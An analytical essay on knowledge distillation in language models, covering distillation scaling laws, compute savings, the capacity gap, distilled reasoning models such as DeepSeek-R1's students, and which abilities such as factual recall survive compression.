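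The student failed to match its teacher mainly because of the training process. In a simplified experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it was training on, and 5,000 passes through the data raised this only to 83%. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still stalled when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but at 37.5% agreement rose to nearly 100%.

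This supports half of the central argument, since a network can represent a solution that training doesn't find. But it also means having a teacher doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Some of the same-size students were more accurate than their teachers, which would have been impossible if they had copied them exactly. But when the teacher was an ensemble and much more accurate than the student, students that matched it more closely usually did better. The ensemble case is closer to what developers want from distillation, which is a small model that performs like a much larger one.

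Ba and Caruana thought better learning algorithms might eventually train small networks on the original data without a large teacher. That would reduce the compute needed to train a model as well as to run it.

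## How much compute distillation saves

As long as good small networks need a teacher, someone has to supply the compute for that teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, works out when distillation during pretraining is worth the compute it takes. Developers report much larger savings when they use distillation to teach reasoning, but those figures leave out the compute spent on the teacher.

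### A scaling law for students

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Their students learned only from a teacher's soft targets. They fitted this formula to 697 distillation runs:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's size, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and the other symbols are fitted constants.

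The formula adds a shortfall, the product of three factors, to the teacher's loss. The first factor, L_T^(−c₀), grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match. The factor in square brackets rises from near 0 when the teacher is weak compared with the student to near 1 when the teacher is much stronger. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, much as in the Chinchilla law.

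For a student with 1 billion parameters that learns from 100 billion tokens and a teacher with a loss of 2.0, the three factors are 0.171, 0.531 and 2.255 with the published constants. Adding their product, 0.204, to the teacher's loss gives a student loss of 2.204. Ordinary training on the same amount of text would give 2.240.

The formula leaves out the teacher's size and training text because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues varied both, and the losses of otherwise identical students fell on a single curve when plotted against the teacher's loss. Their constants give a loss of 2.0 both for a model with 7.9 billion parameters trained on 158 billion tokens and for one with 3 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens, so the two should be equally good teachers. The smaller one takes about 2.5 times as much compute to train but less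 than half as much to run.

The formula's predictions are within about 1% of the measured losses. At a loss of 2.2, 1% is 0.022, which is more than half of the 0.036 by which the teacher in the example improved the student. Some students in the experiments beat weak teachers, which the formula can't predict because its shortfall is always positive. Most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU and on mathematical word problems, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning.

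### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

The table applies the formula to the same 1-billion-parameter student with five different teachers. The second column gives the size each teacher would need to be to reach its loss with 20 training tokens per parameter. The two largest teachers are much larger than any model in the experiments.

| Teacher's loss | Teacher's parameters | Student's loss, 100 billion tokens | Student's loss, 512 billion tokens | Student's loss, 4 trillion tokens |
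| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | 0.9 billion | 2.402 | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 2.250 | 2.222 | 2.211 |
| 2.0 | 7.9 billion | 2.204 | 2.152 | 2.117 |
| 1.8 | 38 billion | 2.214 | 2.177 | 2.147 |
| 1.6 | 350 billion | 2.245 | 2.229 | 2.215 |
| No teacher | | 2.240 | 2.163 | 2.115 |

The student improves as the teacher's loss falls to 2.0, then gets worse as the teacher's loss falls further. This turning point is called the capacity gap. At 100 billion tokens, the student would do slightly better with no teacher than with the 350-billion-parameter teacher.

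Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the right answer is the sum of four equally important patterns, each with a strength of 1, and the student can represent only two of them. The squares of the teacher's strengths can't add up to more than 1.44. A teacher that can represent only the student's two patterns can therefore give each a strength of 0.85, while a teacher that represents all four equally can give each only 0.6. The four-pattern teacher is much closer to the right answer, with an error of 0.80 instead of 1.43. But its student learns the two patterns at a strength of 0.6 and ends up with an error of 1.52, compared with 1.43 for the two-pattern teacher's student.

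An experiment with small networks gave a similar result, although real networks don't have a budget of exactly this kind. The networks had to solve a puzzle that mixed easy and hard cases. As the teacher got larger, a student of fixed size improved and then got worse. The same thing happened when the teacher stayed the same size and trained on more data, so the gap doesn't depend only on size.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a weaker teacher. Researchers have also tried stopping the teacher's training early or distilling through a model of intermediate size.

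### When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation helps most when the student sees a modest amount of text. In the table, the best teacher lowers the student's loss by 0.036 at 100 billion tokens and 0.011 at 512 billion, and the advantage is gone by 4 trillion. A teacher changes how a network learns without changing what a network of that size can represent, so with unlimited text, a 1-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of about 2.08 with or without a teacher.

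Larger students can benefit from distillation for longer, because ordinary training takes longer to catch up. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distilling a 500-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter model to a loss of 2.2 takes about half. They write that these figures include training the teacher, but that must be a mistake, because they find in the same appendix that distillation always takes more compute than ordinary training once the teacher's training is counted.

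A 1-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens with a 7.9-billion-parameter teacher reaches a loss of 2.204. With ordinary training, the same model would need about 190 billion tokens to match that loss.

| Compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP | Ordinary training | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Producing the teacher's targets | 0 | 1.6 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 7.5 |
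| Total | 1.1 | 9.7 |

Distillation nearly halves the compute needed to train the student. But even if the teacher already exists, producing its targets takes more compute than the developer saves. The 3-billion-parameter teacher would produce them with 0.6 units, which brings the total without teacher training to 1.2, about the same as ordinary training.

Busbridge and colleagues find that distilling from an existing teacher saves compute, even after counting the compute needed to produce the teacher's targets, but they assume an unrealistic teacher. They searched for the option that used the least compute, and it had a teacher trained on 10¹⁷ tokens, the most they allowed and about 70,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. That much training lets a very small teacher reach a low loss. Real teachers with the same loss are larger and need more compute to produce targets, so the savings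 will usually be smaller.

### How many students pay for a teacher

Training a teacher can still save compute overall if it has many students. Suppose the teacher takes 100 units of compute to train, and each student takes 20 units from scratch or 4 by distillation. Distillation then saves 16 units per student, so it takes seven students to save more than the 100 units used to train the teacher. The total for seven students, including the teacher, is 128 units, compared with 140 from scratch.

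This example is optimistic because it assumes that distillation cuts the compute for each student fivefold. If distillation only halved that compute, as in the estimate for a 10-billion-parameter model, it would save 10 units per student, and it would take ten students to break even.

Generating the teacher's targets also takes compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running the teacher takes about 2, so a teacher three times as large as the student doubles the compute needed to distill each student. In the example, a student would then take 8 units instead of 4, and it would take nine students to save more compute than training the teacher used. With a teacher ten times as large, targets take 13.3 units per student, and it takes 38 students. If the teacher is more than 12 times as large, no number of students is enough, because generating the targets takes more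 compute than each student saves.

Students that learn from the same text can share one set of targets. If the teacher were ten times as large, the developer would spend the 13.3 units of compute only once, and the savings would make up for them by the eighth student. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full soft targets for 100 billion tokens would fill 10 petabytes. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens saves space, though Busbridge and colleagues found that this made students worse unless they also learned from the actual next token.

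If customers also use the teacher model, even the first student can save compute. Distillation therefore suits large AI companies, which train big models anyway and can sell smaller versions of them.

Of the four uses of compute, running a model is the one that distillation most clearly reduces. The 1-billion-parameter student uses about an eighth as much compute per token as its 7.9-billion-parameter teacher, but it also has a higher loss. A fairer comparison is with a model that has the student's loss but was trained with the usual ratio of text to parameters. That model would have about 2.4 billion parameters, so the saving is closer to 2.4-fold. Training a 1-billion-parameter model to the same loss on a larger amount of ordinary text would save just as much.

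Distillation can also reduce the compute needed to reproduce an ability, if a suitable teacher model already exists and generating its targets takes little compute. It doesn't directly reduce the compute needed for the original discovery or for training the first model with that ability, and finding good distillation methods requires its own experiments.

### What it costs to distil reasoning

The savings look much larger in post-training, where the alternative to distillation is usually reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from the same version of the model, which had already been trained on text written by a teacher model. The scores are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

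| Training | Score | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 55.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text that the student wrote, gave a better result than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. So the student seems to have learned to solve some new problems and to solve familiar ones more reliably.

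The usual explanation for the savings is that a teacher gives much more feedback than reinforcement learning, in which a student may get a single reward for a whole 10,000-token solution. A teacher can grade every token, so the student learns where it went wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* makes this argument, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that AI laboratories give the same reason for using the method.

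A distillation step doesn't take less compute than a reinforcement learning step. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), both methods run two models forward and adjust one of them at each step. Reinforcement learning runs the student and a reference model of the same size, while distillation replaces the reference model with the teacher. With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, distillation uses about a quarter more compute per token, not counting the compute used to generate the answers. In practice, a method that combined distillation with reinforcement learning soon took less time per step than reinforcement learning alone, because the student learned from its teacher to write shorter solutions. Most of the tenfold saving for Qwen3 must therefore come from fewer steps or less text.

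*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an even larger saving, 50- to 100-fold, for self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student. Fewer training steps account for a factor of 7 to 10, and shorter texts and smaller batches account for the rest.

Having a teacher write solutions in advance can also be cheap. In *MENTOR* (2025), which distilled the ability to use software tools, this added about an hour on eight H100s, or $12 at the rental price MIT FutureTech assumed. *MENTOR* adds that whether distillation is worthwhile overall depends on how much people use the student.

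None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation saved about 16,000 GPU-hours on Qwen3-8B, but the developer first had to train the teacher to reason. If that had taken 100,000 GPU-hours (a made-up figure), the developer would have needed to distill seven such students to save more compute than it used on the teacher.

The savings may also shrink on longer tasks. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's feedback became less reliable further into a student's answer, and that training tended to become unstable at the later tokens first. They doubt that current methods will work well for very long reasoning or for AI agents that take many steps.

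### Do better teachers keep cutting running costs?

*The Price of Progress* estimates that running costs fall by a factor of about 3 each year. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the February 2026 essay comparing nanochat with GPT-2, credits distillation with most of that fall. He argues that as the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and can then do what used to require a large model.

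A commenter replied that distillation gives a one-time gain. Small models suddenly get better when developers first adopt it, but after that they improve only as fast as the large ones. For example, the gap between Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3 Pro is presumably about the same as the gap between the 2.5 versions. Any further gain would require a better distillation method.

Byrnes replied that he expects a student model of fixed size, say 50 billion parameters, to do better with a newer Claude Opus model as its teacher than with an older one. The commenter agreed, but said the improvement would come largely from better data.

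The compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance can fall even if the gap between large and small models stays constant. Suppose the best large model scores 60 one year and 70 the next, and a distilled model a tenth as large always scores 10 points less. In the second year, the distilled model scores 60 with a tenth of the compute that score took a year earlier. Byrnes is therefore right about the compute needed to run models, as long as the gap between distilled models and the large models they learn from doesn't widen.

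In pretraining, small student models can't keep improving for long as their teachers improve. As the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 1.6, the loss of a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens improves from 2.402 to 2.204, then worsens to 2.245. Even with an ideal teacher and unlimited text, a model with fewer than about 490 million parameters could never reach a loss of 2.2. A model trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters needs about 2.4 billion parameters to reach that loss, so distillation can cut the cost of running such a model only about fivefold. If running costs fell 3× a year, they would reach this limit in less than 18 months. The limit applies to predicting web text with fixed training methods, whereas the yearly fall in running costs was measured on tasks such as science questions.

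Evidence from post-training supports Byrnes more strongly. Li and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same series. The student improved only a little, even though the teacher scored higher on competition mathematics. It improved much more when they used a version of the same teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and 4-billion-parameter teachers. A student of fixed size can therefore benefit from a newer teacher if that teacher has learned something new.

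A teacher that scores higher than its student does not necessarily improve the student. In another test, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher but had not gone through the same training. After distillation, the student lost nearly all its gains from reinforcement learning.

These experiments support the commenter's point that the gain comes from what the teacher has learned, and Byrnes's point that distillation can pass it on to a small model. But they cover only mathematics, and each teacher was improved only once, so they don't show whether the gains would continue over several generations.

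They also don't show that distillation is the main reason running costs fell. In the Qwen3 comparison, reinforcement learning alone raised the small model's AIME score by 12.6 points, about two thirds of the 19.4 points it gained from on-policy distillation. So small models could have improved substantially without this last round of distillation, though reinforcement learning took ten times as many GPU-hours.

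## Which abilities survive in a much smaller model

Competition mathematics suits small models because solving a problem takes many steps but few obscure facts. The experiments in which students kept improving along with their teachers tested only this kind of mathematics. A student could match its teacher on such problems and still lack much of the teacher's knowledge, so each ability needs to be tested separately.

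### The imitation models of 2023

Soon after ChatGPT came out, many developers trained small open models on its answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

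Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia.

| Imitation data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 questions resembling the test | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on general conversations made the students worse at recalling facts and didn't improve their coding or exam scores. The students had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. Crowd workers without expertise couldn't easily tell a confident wrong answer from a right one.

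The 6,000 targeted questions did help, but so few can't contain many of the facts in the test. The questions probably taught the models to recall facts they had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues see this kind of training mainly as a way to extract existing knowledge, and warn that copying a more knowledgeable model can teach a student model to guess.

These results are weak evidence about what a small model could hold in principle, because the students started from fairly weak models and their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pre-training text. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding ChatGPT answers.

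### Reasoning on short problems

Distillation looked much better once student models could learn from reasoning traces. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and six students that it had trained on R1's output. The scores below come from the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, and the model card. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen-based students learned from about 800,000 samples.

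| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | | 57.2% |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

MATH-500 is an easier set of mathematics problems than AIME, and LiveCodeBench is a regularly updated set of coding problems.

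Training on reasoning traces made even the smallest student better at competition mathematics than OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading general model from the year before. It scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it was still far behind on the science questions of GPQA, where it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

A student model appears to keep less of its teacher's ability when the test is harder. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36% on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA, where guessing among the four options earns 25%, the student scored about 9 points above chance and R1 scored more than 46 points above it.

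The 14-billion-parameter student comes closer to supporting the strong form of the claim, since it reaches 87% of R1's AIME score with a forty-eighth of the parameters. But R1 is a mixture-of-experts model built on DeepSeek-V3 and uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the student saves a lot of memory but cuts compute per token only by a factor of about 2.6. The 32-billion-parameter student saves little compute per token.

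A small model can also make up some of the difference by answering the same question many times. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, which beats a single attempt by R1. If the answers are equally long, though, those 64 attempts take about 12 times as much compute as one attempt by R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that distillation improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than reinforcement learning did, at least with the amount of training DeepSeek gave it. The same was true of Qwen3-8B.

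Other researchers then published large collections of difficult questions with reasoning traces from strong teacher models, as *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes. Student models improved quickly. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, beating DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and coming within about 5 points of R1, though it also started from a newer base model.

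Current methods do seem to have a lower limit on model size. *Stratos* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter teacher to train students with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve grade-school mathematics problems. These students improved but missed the accuracy target that larger students reached. They had only about 10,000 examples, so more training might have helped.

It is less clear whether students reason the way their teachers do. *ReJump* (2025) finds that distilled models pick up the teacher's habits, including exploring alternatives and checking results, but also overthinking and forgetting. One 14-billion-parameter student could do worse than its base model on MATH-500 but better on a number puzzle that rewards exploration. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), however, finds that students can score well without reproducing the teacher's steps.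 These findings can both be true if students copy the teacher's general approach but not its exact steps.

Small differences in these scores mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student repeatedly on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Over the first 25 runs, the model's score ranged from 60% to 80% and averaged about 70%.

### Coding and long tasks

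In DeepSeek's table, the smaller models lose somewhat more coding ability than mathematical ability. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* gives R1's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, as 65.9%. The 7-billion-parameter student kept 57% of that score, compared with 70% of R1's score on AIME, a mathematics exam. The gap between student and teacher is starker on Codeforces, a programming contest website, where the 14-billion-parameter student was rated 1481 and R1 was rated 2029. If these ratings work as they do in chess, the student would beat its teacher about 4% of the time.

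Contest problems are short and precisely specified, and there is little evidence about how well distilled models handle longer work. DeepSeek reports that R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software projects, but its table of results for the distilled models doesn't include that test.

The gap between student and teacher is probably larger on long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose the teacher gets 99.9% of steps right and the student 99%. The difference is hard to notice on a single step, but over 100 steps that all have to be right, the teacher succeeds about 90% of the time and the student about 37%. This exaggerates the problem because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, although a weaker model may also be worse at repairing them.

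*Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student solved about 34% of AIME 2025 problems when given each one alone, but 24% when earlier problems came first in the same conversation. Large models can also get worse as a conversation grows, so this is only indirect evidence that the student's small size caused the drop. A proper test would give a teacher and its student the same hours-long tasks, but there seems to be no good published comparison of that kind for R1's students.

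### Unfamiliar inputs

A student learns from its teacher's behavior on a particular set of examples, and it may pick up shortcuts that work only on those examples. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen students from 1.5-billion-parameter teachers, one task at a time. "OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.

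| Task | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 75.5 | 40.9 and 16.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 81.9 | 78.3 and 51.7 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 93.5 | 84.7 and 74.6 |

The scores are percentages, except in the first row, where they are a similar measure of overlap with the right answer. The 51.7 comes from HANS, which tests pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning. Guessing would score about 50. Kannangara and Dutta report that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. That pattern would count against the strong form, and it appeared with only threefold compression.

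Better training can partly fix this. When the students also learned from reworded versions of each example, their score of 40.9 rose to about 57, but their score on familiar passages fell from 75.5 to about 48. Kannangara and Dutta's method gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stays the same when the example is reworded, but in that test the rewording alone produced nearly all of the gain.

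*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that appropriately configured distillation passes on the teacher's robustness, especially if the teacher had robust training. This is more optimistic than Kannangara and Dutta's view, though they also think the outcome depends on the method. Their student models are narrow specialists, and a general-purpose student trained on trillions of tokens might cope better with unfamiliar text.

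New exams also test this, though less severely. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model averaged about 56% on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release, compared with 70% on AIME 2024. The 2025 exam may simply have been harder.

### What happens to factual recall

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately in a controlled experiment. Mid-training comes between pre-training and post-training and uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. The student model had 1 billion parameters and had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It then trained on another 60 billion, either in the ordinary way or with soft targets from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows the average score on several tests of each ability.

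| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense | Open-ended factual recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 26.1% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Standard distillation | 36.1% | 47.0% | 29.0% |
| Selective distillation | 44.7% | 49.3% | 29.3% |

Distillation greatly improved the student model's reasoning but slightly reduced its ability to produce facts. Multiple-choice exams alone would not have revealed this loss, because scores on them went up.

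He and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher's confidence. The teacher was usually sure of the next token in mathematics and unsure of it in general text. The student had already learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident, but only 5% of those on which it was least confident. The facts still to learn therefore tended to be those on which the teacher was unsure, and for these, soft targets roughly halved the push toward the right answer compared with ordinary training. Selective distillation uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it is most confident, and the actual text for the rest.

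Recall doesn't always decline. When the student started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both recall and reasoning, and after post-training the selectively distilled model recalled slightly more than the ordinary one. But recall never improved nearly as much as reasoning. The comparison also favors distillation in one respect, because running the teacher more than triples the compute, which would have been enough for ordinary training on about 200 billion tokens.

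### Why facts resist compression

A student model can learn one procedure for adding numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen. But it has to store the opening date of each museum, because it can't work out one date from the others.

Information theory sets a minimum for the space a model needs to store a fact. If a founding year could be any of about 500 plausible years, storing it takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. No design can get below that unless other information in the model makes some years more likely than others.

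*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bits a network can store by training GPT-style models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on random data. Random data contains no patterns to generalize from, so the models could predict it only by memorizing it. Memorization stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts.

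For a model with 8 billion parameters, the higher estimate gives

8 × 10⁹ parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 gigabytes

and the lower one gives 2 gigabytes. At the higher rate, R1's 671 billion parameters could hold about 300 gigabytes, so no method of distillation could put everything a full R1 might store into the smaller model.

The ceiling is an extrapolation from smaller models. Developers often store each parameter with 16 bits, so a better training method might fit more knowledge into the same space. An 8-billion-parameter model also fails to recall facts long before it reaches its theoretical capacity. Two gigabytes could hold well over a billion founding years if the model stored nothing else, but it also has to store language and skills, and it sees many facts too rarely to learn them.

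#### Accuracy and model size in 2026

Recent measurements show that factual recall depends heavily on model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from well-known to very obscure. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token. R1's total of 671 billion parameters is therefore the relevant figure for its knowledge, although it overstates R1's compute.

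Newer models did not have noticeably more knowledge than older models of the same size. Across 100 dated models, accuracy at fixed size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that accuracy would have risen ten times as fast if knowledge at a given size had grown as quickly as general benchmark performance has. The data are still consistent with a gain of up to about 4 points a year.

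The close fit between size and accuracy is partly due to how the test was built. Li removed any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which makes accuracy track capability more closely. The result about time depends less directly on this filtering.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, reached a similar conclusion from a different task. They asked models for 10 scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

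quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama models, while a tenfold increase in published works raised it by about 0.08. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 0.054, so nearly everything it cited was wrong or invented.

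A model can get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall it, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes the two. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The best large models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting those models reason before answering reduced the failures to 11–12%. Reasoning can therefore help a model recall some of the facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts that a small model never stored.

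### Can a small model look facts up?

A small model might not need to memorize what it can search for. Andrej Karpathy calls the ideal small model a "cognitive core", which would give up encyclopedic knowledge but keep the ability to reason and use tools, and would look up the facts it lacks. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work that partly supports this idea. In that work, models reliably recalled only popular subjects and needed retrieval for obscure ones.

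Retrieval probably solves the problem for questions such as when a particular museum opened, but only if the model recognizes that it doesn't know the answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) asked distilled reasoning models about events after their training data ended, and they declined to answer only 8.15% of the time. Models that have a search tool and are trained to use it might do better.

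A student that copies its teacher may also learn to skip searches that it needs, because the teacher has less reason to search when it can answer from memory. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026), which studies the distillation of search agents, points out that even a question with many steps can be easy for a teacher that has memorized facts about the people or places involved. This seems fixable, since developers can choose questions the teacher can't answer from memory.

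Knowing what to search for is a harder problem. A chemist who reads about an unexpected result may remember a similar reaction from another field, but someone who has never heard of that reaction wouldn't think to look it up. Small student models score relatively low on GPQA, which tests knowledge and reasoning together. That fits this explanation, but DeepSeek's table doesn't show how much a search tool would have helped.

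Looking things up also takes compute, so a small model with a search engine doesn't necessarily use less compute than a larger model without one. For example, if an 8-billion-parameter model reads 10,000 tokens of search results, it uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. R1 could use less than a quarter of that to write 500 tokens without searching. The small model still needs far less memory, which matters on a phone or laptop.

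### Very small networks that solve puzzles

If knowledge takes up most of a model's capacity, a model that needs little knowledge might be very small. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. These puzzles show a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the network beat R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with less than 0.01% of their parameters, though newer large models have since scored much higher.

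The network reuses those parameters repeatedly on each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that it starts with a rough answer and a set of internal notes, revises the notes several times, and then uses them to revise the answer. It can repeat this process up to 16 times, so parameter count understates the computation used on each puzzle. The repetition seems to be what matters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that credit repetition for most of the success of a related 27-million-parameter network, although its designer had emphasized its hierarchy of fast and slow parts.

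This is good evidence that some kinds of reasoning need very few parameters. But the tiny network learned only to do puzzles, without a general-purpose teacher model, so its results aren't evidence that a large model can be compressed to that size. It can't read a question in English, write a program or say who wrote a book. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3 megabytes of information.

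R1 could attempt the same puzzles, along with thousands of other tasks, without a network built specifically for them. A fair comparison would have to include a separate small network for each task, and the compute and labor needed to develop it.

### Cheap models that nearly match flagships

Developers in 2026 also sell cheaper models that score close to their flagships on popular benchmarks. Buyers usually don't know how large either model is or how the developer trained it, so the close scores are less conclusive evidence for nearly lossless distillation than they appear. A low price can also reflect better hardware, a lower profit margin or a mixture-of-experts design.

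He and colleagues cite reports from Google's Gemma team and Meta Superintelligence Labs as examples of distillation's growing role in training leading models. These examples don't show that any particular cheap model was distilled from the same company's flagship, or that distillation accounts for most of its ability.

Outsiders can sometimes identify the teacher model a student was trained on. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) correctly picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven R1-trained students it tested. When the method had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, it identified R1 for none of them. Companies with closed models often show only answers or summaries, so this test can't settle most of the interesting cases.

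Estimating a model's size from how much it knows doesn't settle them either. Li's estimates for closed models can be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors for two models were independent, the estimated ratio of their sizes could be off by a factor of nearly five. Estimates for models from the same company may share some errors, which would make the comparison more accurate, but a policy of refusing to answer when uncertain can make a model look smaller than it is.

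DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 trailed R1 by 3.4 points on MATH-500, 10.1 on AIME, 12.4 on GPQA and 12.8 on LiveCodeBench. Harder tests may therefore reveal a considerable gap that an easy benchmark misses. Obscure facts should separate a small model from a large one even more clearly, and they are easy to test. Long tasks would matter more to many customers, but they take much longer to run and score.

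## Whether distillation lets developers with less compute keep up

A student model that trails its teacher on hard tests can still be very useful to a developer that could never have trained the teacher itself. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused several Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models on a huge scale. If training on another model's outputs works well, a shortage of compute may hinder developers much less in following the leaders than in overtaking them.

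### Learning from another company's model

A company that distils its own model can record the teacher's token probabilities, read all of its reasoning and choose the teacher that best suits the student. A developer that learns from a competitor's model usually gets only text, and the competitor may hide the reasoning or show only a summary. LawAI, a legal research group, sees no evidence that outsiders have obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that Chinese developers have tried to obtain their models' hidden reasoning.

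Outsiders can use a model's grades as well as its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. The student model then learns from its own attempts, but it gets less feedback than it would from on-policy distillation.

The outsider's main advantage is that someone else has already trained the teacher, so even a single student can save compute.

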